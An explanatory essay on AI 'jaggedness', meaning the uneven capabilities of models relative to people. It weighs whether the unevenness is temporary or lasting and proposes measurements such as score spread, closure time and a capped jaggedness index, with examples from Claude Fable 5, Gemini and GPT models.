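# Testing whether the uneven capabilities of AI are temporary or lasting

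## What uneven AI capability is, and the two views of its future

Jaggedness is unevenness in what an AI system can do, judged against what people find easy or hard. A clear case from July 2026 involves a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That month it helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, according to Fortune (2026). The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move every point of a space to a new position using formulas with only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first.

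Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The conjecture therefore fails in every dimension above two; the two-dimensional case remains open, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the counterexample in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step.

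The same month, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested Fable 5 and five other leading models on ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions about pictures. One task is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and another is to follow a rope through its crossings and read off the labels along it. Fable 5 answered 3 of the 85 questions correctly. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. When Fable 5 could write and run its own image-analysis code, it answered 43 correctly, but took nearly 14 minutes per picture and still got every question about tangled loops wrong.

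Contrasts like this often go wrong because they compare two different products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, complained in April 2026 that some people judge AI by the blunders of a free, outdated voice mode while others judge it by the best paid coding model. Here one model did both things. The evidence is still lopsided, though, because Alpöge announced a single success that people helped produce, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted every failure on a fixed set.

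### The vocabulary of testing

An *item* is a single question or task with a checkable answer, such as one ActiveVision picture with its question. A *battery* is a fixed set of tests covering several skills, given to every model being compared. ActiveVision alone is too narrow to be a battery because all 17 of its task types depend on careful looking, but a battery could combine it with tests of arithmetic, coding and recall. A *generation* is one release in a developer's sequence of models, and a *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a line of descent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are two generations of the Claude family. They answered 4 and 2 of the 85 items correctly, a difference too small to be meaningful.

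The *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items as the model. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe two obvious groups: a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. The choice matters because a model can perform far above the average adult and well below the specialist. Morris and colleagues insist on using groups because individual people's abilities are uneven too.

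An *easy task* is one that a stated share of ordinary adults solve without training when tested. By that standard, the claim that ActiveVision is easy is plausible but weakly supported. The lowest-scoring participant got 94.1%, but there were only three participants, too few to represent ordinary adults.

Jaggedness has to be measured against human performance because nothing in the tasks themselves ranks them by difficulty. Fable 5's record looks strange only because nearly everyone can follow a rope and almost nobody can find a polynomial map. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept. Under their proposed index, a model is perfectly smooth if it is equally far above, or equally far below, the human baseline on every task.

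Unevenness also appears within a single skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines jagged competence as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users experience it, getting a correct answer to one prompt and then a confident wrong answer to a prompt that looks almost the same. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts how researchers at Apple produced this effect on purpose by adding irrelevant details to school word problems, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. An average score over many items can hide such failures.

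### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, before the current word for it was in use. He noted that high-level reasoning needed little computation compared with low-level perception, so machines could excel at tasks people find demanding and struggle with those they do easily. Fable 5's performance in July fits that description fairly well.

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. The experimenters called the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier. The consultants could not tell which side a task fell on from how hard it felt.

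Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" followed in 2024. The Indian Express reports that he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This contrast is his most relevant point for the future of AI. An examiner can learn a lot about a child's arithmetic from a few sums, and something about her reading too. If a model's skills lack these correlations, success on hard problems doesn't show that it can solve easier ones, and improvement in one skill may not bring improvement in another.

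### The case that jaggedness will last

In an October 2025 talk, published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET gave four reasons to expect AI capabilities to remain uneven. One is that some tasks are easier to verify than others. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. Programs and mathematical answers are easy to check, but it takes years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Toner also gives the example of arranging a summer of camps for two or three children, which doesn't require great intellect but has no obvious score to train on.

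Toner's next reason is that some work depends on context that won't fit in a prompt. A code base is already text, so a user can paste it in. By contrast, a colleague of hers who manages grant money at the university has to know which of several portals to use, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to ask for an exception. Another reason is adversaries. A chemist using AI in her own research has nobody trying to trip it up, but an agent on the open web has to cope with attackers who plant instructions in the material it reads. The last reason is physical work, which she says is part of some jobs that look purely mental. An event planner, for example, does better after walking around the venue.

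These reasons explain a lot about jobs but less about the rope and the grassland. A program generates ActiveVision's scenes along with their exact answers, everything the viewer needs is in one picture, no adversary interferes, and nobody has to touch anything. On Toner's account, training should fix a weakness like that once a developer cares about it. If it doesn't, the weakness has a cause she did not list.

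Uneven capability could have a lasting cause. According to The Yale Review, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued that models generalise dramatically worse than people do and that there is no easy fix. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jagged intelligence to missing abilities such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The paper concedes that developers may well patch any particular example in the next release. This matters for test design because a missing ability would survive the patch and cause failures elsewhere.

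Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant experiment, points out in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as they do them. He suspects this problem may be harder to solve than researchers expect. If so, AI could be superhuman in many areas yet never cover the full range of human work.

Mollick's other argument is about bottlenecks: a system is only as functional as its worst component, so a small weakness can block a whole job. He cites a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, the standard summaries of medical evidence, in two days. The researchers put the same work at about 12 years of human labour. The model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, and although those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, somebody still had to deal with them. (Some of his bottlenecks,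 such as the time a clinical trial takes, lie in institutions and would remain however even the model's abilities became. They aren't jaggedness.)

Mollick also concedes that developers concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, and that solving it makes the system improve suddenly, as happened with mathematics once weak maths became an obvious barrier. But he argues that every such jump so far has left other gaps where people are needed. Someone could test this by counting the gaps that remain after each jump.

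Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, and they describe it as a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods. Their support for this is thin. It rests partly on work about abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow, and they acknowledge that other researchers have attributed this unpredictability to the choice of scoring method. They leave measuring real models to future research.

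### The case that it will pass

The opposing view is that today's unevenness is a stage of development, and that general improvement will raise the weak skills along with the strong ones. Toner considers a chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* the purest expression of this view. The chart shows the computing power behind successive models and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. The trend then continues in a straight line up to an automated AI researcher.

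The school-level labels imply that a model's skills rise together as a child's do, which Karpathy denied. Toner points out that leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, scored around 50% on a test of PhD-level science questions while struggling to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. No high schooler has that mix of abilities. But the transient view doesn't depend on the comparison with schooling. It requires only that broad gains eventually reach the weak skills too, and there is precedent for this. GPT-3 was unreliable at simple arithmetic in 2020, and six years later a language model helped settle a question that had been open since before the Second World War.

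A faster example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of gamelike puzzles without instructions, which François Chollet released in March 2026. In April, The Indian Express reported that an average untrained person could solve all of them and the leading AI systems could master none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since completed levels of these games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves it used on each level with a human baseline. Once a frontier model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Sceptics can point to a new gap on ActiveVision, but its published results date from July and include no model as new as Astra, so the two tests don't yet settle whether such gaps last.

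On the transient view, once AI systems can do AI research, they can work on whatever weaknesses general progress has left until none remain. Morris and colleagues grant, in a section on alternative views, that a sufficiently advanced system might, almost by definition, direct its own learning to remove any relative deficit. The argument is strong for weaknesses that come from neglect, because automated researchers would make it easy to give them attention. It is weaker where Toner's first reason applies. An automated researcher trying to improve a model's judgement about business strategy would still have to find out which strategies were good, and that may take years.

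Tomas Pueyo reaches the same practical result by a different argument, which Mollick sets out to answer. Pueyo argues that human ability is mostly fixed, while AI ability is growing fast. A model may remain relatively bad at running a vending machine, but this won't matter if its worst skill ends up above the best human's. AI ability can stay uneven on this view, as long as every part of the frontier passes the human level. There would then be no easy tasks that the model fails. Aschenbrenner's view implies the stronger claim that the skills themselves become more even. A test could easily show that Pueyo is right and Aschenbrenner is wrong, or be too coarse to distinguish their views.

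Mollick doubts that the AI frontier will pass people in every area, and his main example is memory. Toner's view doesn't depend on that doubt. She says explicitly that continued jaggedness is consistent with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption in the short run. Nobody in this dispute thinks that AI has stopped improving. Toner objects to extrapolating a trend to its end point while ignoring the order in which abilities arrive and the years that may separate them. Neither she nor Morris and colleagues say how many years, so their view, as stated, could still hold whether a particular gap closes in 2027 or 2040.

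## Turning the two views into predictions that can fail

Stated loosely, both views fit almost any result. Someone who expects jaggedness to last can point to another gap when one closes, and someone who expects it to pass can wait for the next release when a gap stays open. A tester therefore has to split each view into versions specific enough that a result could show them to be wrong.

### Four versions of the two views

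Toner mentions three ways the frontier could change shape: the spikes could get spikier, the whole frontier could expand evenly, or the hollows could fill in. A test also has to measure human performance on the same scale and check whether today's gaps are the ones that remain. Most arguments so far fit one of four versions.

On the *vanishing* version, weak skills catch up with strong ones until the gaps are gone. Aschenbrenner's chart implies this.

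On the *overtaking* version, a model's weak skills stay weak relative to its strengths, but even the weakest ends up above human level. This is Pueyo's position. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, adds that when a very jagged system's worst performance reaches human level, its average will be far above that level. Coey also thinks the gap between best and worst is growing and the worst is still well below human level, though the essay gives no measurements.

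On the *turnover* version, old gaps close and new ones keep appearing, as Mollick says has happened after every jump so far.

The *fixed-gaps* version predicts that the same gaps will stay open from one generation of AI to the next. One Useful Thing describes two drawings by Colin Fraser in which AI is superhuman in some areas, but elsewhere is far below people or doesn't overlap with them at all. The same post cites an attempt to map AI abilities in which reading, maths and reasoning improved rapidly but memory hardly improved.

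The predictions of vanishing gaps and fixed gaps contradict each other if they refer to the same gaps and the same period. Most other pairs of predictions can both be true. Turnover could continue for ten years and then end in vanishing or overtaking. Turnover and fixed gaps can also coexist, if developers repair most weaknesses while one, such as memory, persists despite their efforts.

Overtaking could support either view, depending on the measure. It would favor the transient view if testers count failures on easy tasks, and the lasting view, which in Toner's version allows for overtaking, if they measure evenness. Testers have to decide how to classify it before they see any results.

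### What each version predicts

Six measurements can help to separate these versions:

- *Spread* is the standard deviation of one model's scores across the skills in a battery.
- *Improvement rates* compare how fast weak and strong skills get better.
- *Closure time* runs from the discovery of a failure to its closure, the point at which the model's failure rate on that item and on unseen variants of it falls below a threshold set in advance.
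- *Search cost* is the effort needed to find one new, confirmed easy task that the model fails.
- *Clustering* is the tendency of different-looking failures to occur together.
- *Agreement across families* is the extent to which different developers' models have the same gaps and close them in the same order.

The people named above state their views more loosely than they appear in the table, which shows what each version implies if taken strictly. The last column lists results that all four versions allow.

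| Measurement | Vanishing | Overtaking | Turnover | Fixed gaps | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Falls, on new batteries too | Stays wide while the lowest score passes human level | Falls on an old battery, stays wide on a new one | Stays wide, with the same skills lowest | The average score rises |
| Improvement rates | Weak skills improve faster than strong ones | Weak skills improve, but no faster than strong ones | A weak skill speeds up once developers work on it | The weakest skills barely improve | Most skills improve |
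| Closure time | Gets shorter with each generation | Every easy-task failure closes eventually | Failures close, and others replace them | A core of failures never closes | Old published failures close |
| Search cost | Rises until searchers find nothing | Rises until searchers find nothing | Stays roughly level | Stays low in the same weak areas | Someone finds one more failure |
| Clustering | Any clusters shrink away | Clusters sink below the human bar for failure | Old clusters go and different ones form | The same clusters survive each generation | Failures cluster in one generation |
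| Agreement across families | All families lose their gaps | No firm prediction | Families have different gaps open at any one time | Families share the gaps that stay open | Families share some weaknesses today |

The entry for spread under turnover is easy to get wrong. A test battery written in 2024 covers the gaps people knew about then. If those gaps close and new ones open elsewhere, spread on the old battery falls, which seems to confirm vanishing. The new gaps can show up only in a fresh set of skills, chosen by a rule that ignores how current models score.

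Fixing old published failures doesn't show which view is right, because even a model with a permanent weakness can learn the answers to particular questions. Once a failure is famous, the developer has a reason to fix it and the exact question to train on. So if today's models avoid all twenty mistakes on a list from 2024, that is the result predicted in every column. One new blunder by the latest model doesn't show that the unevenness is lasting either, since Vanishing also allows for blunders until the process is complete.

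No single measurement separates all four versions. Vanishing and overtaking predict the same search cost, so a tester needs spread or improvement rates to tell them apart. Vanishing and turnover both allow failures to close, but they predict different search costs. Closure time is most useful for telling turnover from fixed gaps.

### How much a result is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither view. Readers can update by multiplying the odds they gave before the test by the ratio.

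Suppose that researchers find 20 new easy-task failures in a model and retest its successors a year later. They decide beforehand that under vanishing each failure has an 80% chance of closing within the year, and under fixed gaps a 50% chance. (These numbers are invented for the example.) Fifteen of the 20 close. Each closure is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable under vanishing, and each failure that stays open is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. If the failures are independent, the ratio for the whole result is

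1.6¹⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 11.8.

A reader who started at even odds should now put the odds that the unevenness will vanish at about 12 to 1, or 92%. One who started at 4 to 1 against should now be at about 3 to 1 in favour.

That result is strong evidence for the transient view only when the alternative is fixed gaps. The lasting view also includes turnover, which might predict the same 80% closure rate. If a reader thinks turnover and fixed gaps are equally probable forms of the lasting view, the probability of the result under that view is the average of its probabilities under the two forms, and the ratio drops from 11.8 to 1.8. It could not have exceeded 2 even if all 20 failures had closed. Closure alone is therefore weak evidence that jaggedness is passing, and a tester who reports only the larger ratio overstates that evidence by leaving out turnover.

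Whether the failures are independent matters just as much. Suppose the 20 failures come from four underlying weaknesses, with five failures each, and each group closes or stays open as a whole. Then the 15 closures count as only three events, and the comparison with fixed gaps gives 1.6³ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 instead of 11.8. Rows of the table can also depend on each other. If weak skills improve faster than strong ones on some scale, the spread on that scale tends to fall arithmetically, so a tester shouldn't multiply the two ratios as if they were independent evidence.

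### Why clustering alone is ambiguous

Suppose somebody finds 200 varied failures and shows that three weaknesses explain most of them. This statistical result fits both views equally well. Three repairs might remove nearly all the failures, or the weaknesses might be things the model can't do, which will keep causing failures in tasks nobody has tried yet.

Each reading has an example that suggests it. Poor generalisation, which The Yale Review quotes Sutskever as calling "a very fundamental thing", would be a shared deficit with no quick repair. One Useful Thing describes a shared weakness that developers repaired. AI systems could already summarise a book for a slide deck, but they had to build the slides by writing code because their image generation was too poor. Once Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw good slides with legible text, presentations and other visual documents improved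 together. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term *reverse salient* for a single problem that holds back a whole system.

Test scores can fit both views. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave nine tests to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. Two of the tests each had 39 questions about balanced scales and used the same mathematical framework, but one described the scales in words and the other drew them. The models came close to mastering the verbal test but improved much more slowly on the visual one. They also improved slowly at spotting what was missing from an image. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues speculate that current architectures can't build an integrated representation of a scene, but they also say that the visual training data may be insufficient. The first explanation suggests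 a lasting limit, while the second suggests a weakness that better training data could fix.

Changing the training is a better way to tell the two views apart. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a finite budget of updates that different skills compete for. They predict that making a model bigger while keeping a narrow training objective will leave some minimum of unevenness, and that adding an explicit objective for a neglected skill will revive it. On this account, a gap caused by neglect could last for many generations and still be repairable. A tester could therefore add training for one suspected weakness and check whether the rest of the cluster also improves, especially on items unlike the new training material. If it does, the cluster was repairable. If it doesn't, the limit reading gets some support,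 though the added training may just have been poorly designed.

Shu and Wei's theory doesn't yet strongly support either view. They haven't tested it on a trained model, and they don't say how large the minimum unevenness should be. Their proof that uneven training effort must produce uneven gains also has a gap, because it allows a unit of effort to yield more at some points in training than at others. For example, one skill could receive one unit when each unit yields two points, and another could receive two units when each yields one point. Both skills would gain two points despite the uneven effort.

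### Gans's model: smaller gaps, equally uneven

The overtaking version follows from quite simple assumptions, which the economist Joshua Gans sets out in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks next to each other. The AI has the correct answer at certain points. For any task in between, it takes the value on a straight line joining the two nearest of those answers.

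Gans makes two main assumptions. The first is that the known points form a Poisson process, meaning they fall randomly and independently along the line, with the same average density λ everywhere. The second is that the correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path that is equally rough everywhere. The variance of the difference between the answers to two tasks equals the distance between the tasks.

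Take a task x in the gap between known points a and b. The expected squared error of the AI's answer is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This is zero at both ends of the gap. It peaks in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length, and its average is a sixth of the length. A longer gap therefore means larger errors.

Because the known points are placed at random, the probability that the gap after any one of them is longer than ℓ is e^(−λℓ). The gap lengths therefore follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1.

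Now suppose the AI improves and the density rises by a factor of S. A random scatter at the higher density is statistically the same as the old one with every distance divided by S. The mean and standard deviation of the gaps both become 1/(Sλ), so their ratio is still 1. Alternatively, the old points can stay in place while new ones are scattered among them. Some gaps then split and others stay intact for a while, but no gap grows and no task's error increases. In both cases, typical errors fall and relative unevenness stays the same.

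Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Doubling the density of the supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the walker safer everywhere, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans. A benchmark that samples each gap equally misses this greater exposure to long gaps. In the random version of the model, such a benchmark gives an average error of 1/(6λ), while a user whose tasks fall evenly along the line experiences an average error of 1/(3λ).

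The model includes a fixed tolerance for error, which can stand in for the human level. Suppose this tolerance is three times the AI's average error. Only gaps whose peak error exceeds the tolerance contain failures, and about 9% of tasks lie in such gaps. If the density doubles, that share drops to 0.3%. This is overtaking, because failures that a person would avoid have almost disappeared even though the ratio is still exactly 1.

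It also shows how two honest testers could disagree about the same data. When the density doubles, the standard deviation of the errors halves. A tester who measures it directly reports that the AI is becoming more even. Another takes logarithms first, which turns equal ratios into equal distances, and finds no change at all. (Scores have a similar problem, since accuracy and log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, can give different trends.)

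### What happens when the assumptions fail

The constant ratio of 1 depends on random placement, and developers don't place their training effort at random. On a line whose two halves start with densities of 10 and 1, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean across all the gaps is about 2.2. If both densities grow by the same factor, the ratio stays at 2.2. If the developer doubles the density only in the half that is already well covered, the ratio rises to 3.2, and errors in the neglected half don't fall. Gans notes that uneven coverage of this kind can leave persistently hard regions even in a very large model.

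Deliberate repair can have the opposite effect. On the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, the ratio is 0.6. Adding a support in the middle of the long span gives spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and lowers the ratio to 0.28. Adding it in the middle of the short span instead gives spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres and raises the ratio to 0.99. Gans proves that one extra point helps users most when it splits the longest gap in half. A benchmark that weights all gaps equally would give the developer the same credit for splitting any of them. In this model, jaggedness doesn't have to last, but progress that ignores where the gaps are won't reduce relative unevenness.

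If the known points inside a large model are randomly placed and roughness is equal, the type of task shouldn't help to predict where the model fails. A tester can check this prediction without seeing the points. The scale problems that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used are evidence against it, because whether a problem is given in words or pictures strongly predicts how well a model does, even though the underlying mathematics is the same.

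Equal roughness is doubtful too. In many tasks the correct answer barely changes over a wide range of inputs and then flips. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies a task of this type in small neural networks. Each network receives a board of numbers in five slots and predicts the category of the next board. The total in slot 1 determines which of three categories a board belongs to, with sharp cutoffs between them, and the prediction also depends on earlier boards. The networks' category mistakes concentrate near the cutoffs.

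The same experiment also tests random placement. After the networks were trained on the prediction alone, the slot-1 total could be read from a network's internal state with 97–98% accuracy, compared with only 5–10% for the totals in the four slots that didn't matter. The networks picked up what the training rewarded. Because this is a single-author preprint about tiny networks on an artificial task, it shows that Gans's assumptions can fail, but it doesn't show how badly they fail in a commercial model.

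If failures cluster near sharp boundaries, test items sampled evenly across a subject will mostly miss them. To find them, a tester should vary an item in small steps across the point where the right answer changes.

### What to fix before the test

The tester should choose the skills first, because adding or dropping one can reverse the result. Morris and colleagues illustrate their jaggedness index, which is the spread of a model's scores measured in human standard deviations, with two skills. The index falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro because the visual reasoning score moves closer to the maths score. With a hypothetical third skill on which both models score two standard deviations below people, the index instead rises slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76. As possible sources of skills, Morris and colleagues mention theories of human cognition with ten to twenty broad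 categories, a US list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills. The tester should pick one list, and a rule for sampling from it, before looking at any scores.

The threshold for human performance needs to specify a population and the share of it that must pass, and the test needs enough participants to measure that share. If only 80% of adults can solve a task, three randomly chosen adults will still all solve it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

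The scale needs the same treatment, including the rule for extreme scores. Morris and colleagues suggest a cap, for example counting anything more than three standard deviations above the human average as exactly three, to keep one superhuman skill from dominating the index. But once a model passes the cap on every skill, its index is zero however uneven its skills are, the same result as if the unevenness had vanished. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to keep the uncapped scores or use harder items.

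The time window should cover several model generations, and the tester should define a generation so that minor updates don't count. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, one debater asks the other what they might observe in 2025 that would suggest transfer, the carrying over of learning from one area to another, was working much better than expected. That question has a date and a direction, but to make it a test, the two would also have to agree on how large an improvement counts as "much better".

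Finally, each version needs a result that would count against it. For example, searchers could spend 200 hours with each new model over two years and at least three generations. If they still find 20 or more confirmed easy-task failures in the last model, vanishing and overtaking fail for that period. If they find no more than one, turnover and fixed gaps fail. Anything in between is inconclusive. The right cut-offs depend on a pilot search, and each should be a result that is improbable under the version it counts against and reasonably probable under a rival. Passing even a strict-sounding cut-off has a likelihood ratio near 1 if every version would probably pass it.

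The lasting view especially needs an end date, because "jaggedness will persist" doesn't include a date for checking it. A supporter who predicts that jaggedness will persist until at least the end of 2030 will be wrong if it disappears before then. The transient view also needs a deadline, because without one its supporters can always say that a remaining gap will close later.

A test that depends only on a date can also favor the wrong side. If AI progress stalls, gaps will still be open in 2030, but nobody will have learned whether they survive general improvement. Tying the test to a capability level avoids this problem. Those who hold the lasting view could predict that models will still fail a stated number of easy tasks when their median skill is two human standard deviations above the average adult. Models may never reach that level, so the tester should also set a date on which the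 test lapses without a winner.

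## Measuring the spread of one model's scores over successive generations

If AI is becoming more even, the scores of successive models on a fixed battery should draw closer together. Checking this takes five steps:

1. Choose the skills, and a test for each.
2. Give the tests to a sample of people, and record the mean and standard deviation of their scores on each one.
3. Give the model the same tests. Subtract the human mean from each of its scores and divide by the human standard deviation, so that every skill is on one scale.
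4. Take the standard deviation of those standardised scores. This is the spread.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each generation, and put an error bar on every spread.

Few batteries have gone beyond the second step. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people. They propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The sample also has to be fairly large, because a standard deviation estimated from 10 people has a standard error of about 24%, against 7% for 100 people, and that error carries over into every standardised score.

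The testing conditions have to stay the same from one generation to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that the score then depends on the software around the model. Fable 5, for example, did far better on ActiveVision once it could run its own code. A tester who allowed code only for the newer generation could shrink the spread without any change in the model. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) suggests running the tests with full tools, degraded tools and no tools.

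A tester can calculate error bars for the spread with the bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the spread each time. Redrawing the items shows how much the spread depends on the particular questions, and redrawing the skills shows how much it depends on which skills were chosen. The choice of skills is usually the larger concern when there are only ten or so.

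Random error also makes the measured spread too large, because it pushes scores apart even when the underlying abilities are equal. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, corrects for this by taking the variance of a model's results around a smooth trend, subtracting the average squared standard error, and taking the square root of what remains. If the average squared standard error exceeds the variance, the spread is recorded as zero. The same correction works for scores on a set of skills, and it can change the conclusion about whether a model's unevenness is temporary or lasting.

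### Which skills to include

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of test battery. A cognitive battery covers abilities such as memory and reasoning. Its categories come from research on people and are manageable in number, but a high score in one may not translate into useful work, and the categories may leave out skills that only machines have. A practical-skill battery covers skills such as writing and coding. Its results are easier to interpret and many of the tests already exist, but a complete list of skills is too long to use, and it is hard to justify choosing only a few. A deployed-use battery is based on what people ask AI to do.

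The deployed-use battery is the riskiest of the three for comparing generations. Morris and colleagues warn that its categories shift with the economy and lag behind the technology. Users also learn what a model is bad at and stop asking for it, so a gap can disappear from the usage data while the model still has it. Testers who weight skills by use should take the weights from one date and apply them to every generation.

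The cognitive battery is the best developed. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They want private test questions, several formats for each faculty and an independent check of the results. They say good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so a battery built from existing tests will leave out several areas where models might have gaps.

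*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how four OpenAI models from several generations scored on a practical-skill battery of 615 open-ended analytical questions. When graders gave partial credit, the average rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4. When they counted only complete answers, it rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. These averages don't show whether scores in the different disciplines moved closer together, but they show that the scoring rule can determine how much room later models have to improve. The strict rule is the better choice for a tester who expects several more generations.

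Each skill's score is an average too. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They propose measuring how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and treating a small spread as a sign of generality. The idea is useful, but their formula works poorly for comparing generations. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a larger spread than one that solves everything only up to difficulty 5, so the better model counts as less general. Plotting success against difficulty for each skill avoids this problem.

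### The jaggedness index and its cap

Morris and colleagues turn the procedure into a single number, the jaggedness index J. For each task they take the model's score x, the human mean μ and the human standard deviation σ, and calculate

z = (x − μ) / σ.

They then clip the result so that it stays between −C and C, where C is the cap. The index is the standard deviation of the N clipped values around their mean z̄:

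J = √( Σ(z − z̄)² / N ).

The indices of 1.50 and 0.91 for two Gemini models come from only two tests. On AIME 2025, a competition paper with 15 maths questions, the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the human average is 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its z is −1.02. With two values, J is half the distance between them, which is 1.50 for this model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75% on the same tests, so its z values are 2.29 and 0.47 and its J is 0.91.

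Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57, the highest each test allows. Its J would be 0.47, and all of that unevenness would come from the tests. The maths baseline is also the average for competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues call experts, while the puzzle baseline is the average for people in general. If ordinary adults had set the maths baseline, both models would probably have hit a cap of 3, and the two indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

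Once a model scores far above people, the cap can make the index J fall even as the model's skills become more uneven. Suppose a model's unclipped z values on three skills are 1, 4 and 6. With C = 3, they become 1, 3 and 3, and J is 0.94. Its successor's values are 4, 8 and 15, which are all clipped to 3, so J is zero. Without the cap, the standard deviation would have risen from 2.1 to 4.5.

Clipping also hides changes at the bottom. This matters more for easy tasks because nearly everybody solves them, which makes the human standard deviation small. If people average 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that scores 4% is 46 standard deviations below them, and a later model that scores 80% is still 8 below. Both are clipped to −3, so most of a gap can close without changing the index.

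Morris and colleagues suggest tying the cap to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, which would make it less arbitrary but solve neither problem. As an alternative, they propose a method based on medians, which extreme scores hardly affect. But in a test of jaggedness, the extreme scores may be the gaps the test is meant to detect, and a median can fail to reflect gaps in almost half of the skills in a battery.

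### Nine tests and six Gemini models

The fullest published data on one model family come from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues. They adapted 11 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test for adults, for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. The researchers left out the subtests that require drawing or handling objects, so they had no score for processing speed.

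On this scale, people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The six models scored 114 to 145 on verbal comprehension and 139 to 150 on working memory, but only 50 to 81 on perceptual reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest perceptual reasoning score, which is around the 10th percentile, and the other five models were below the 1st. Within perceptual reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average person on puzzles about balanced scales but was at the 0.1th percentile at spotting what was missing from a picture.

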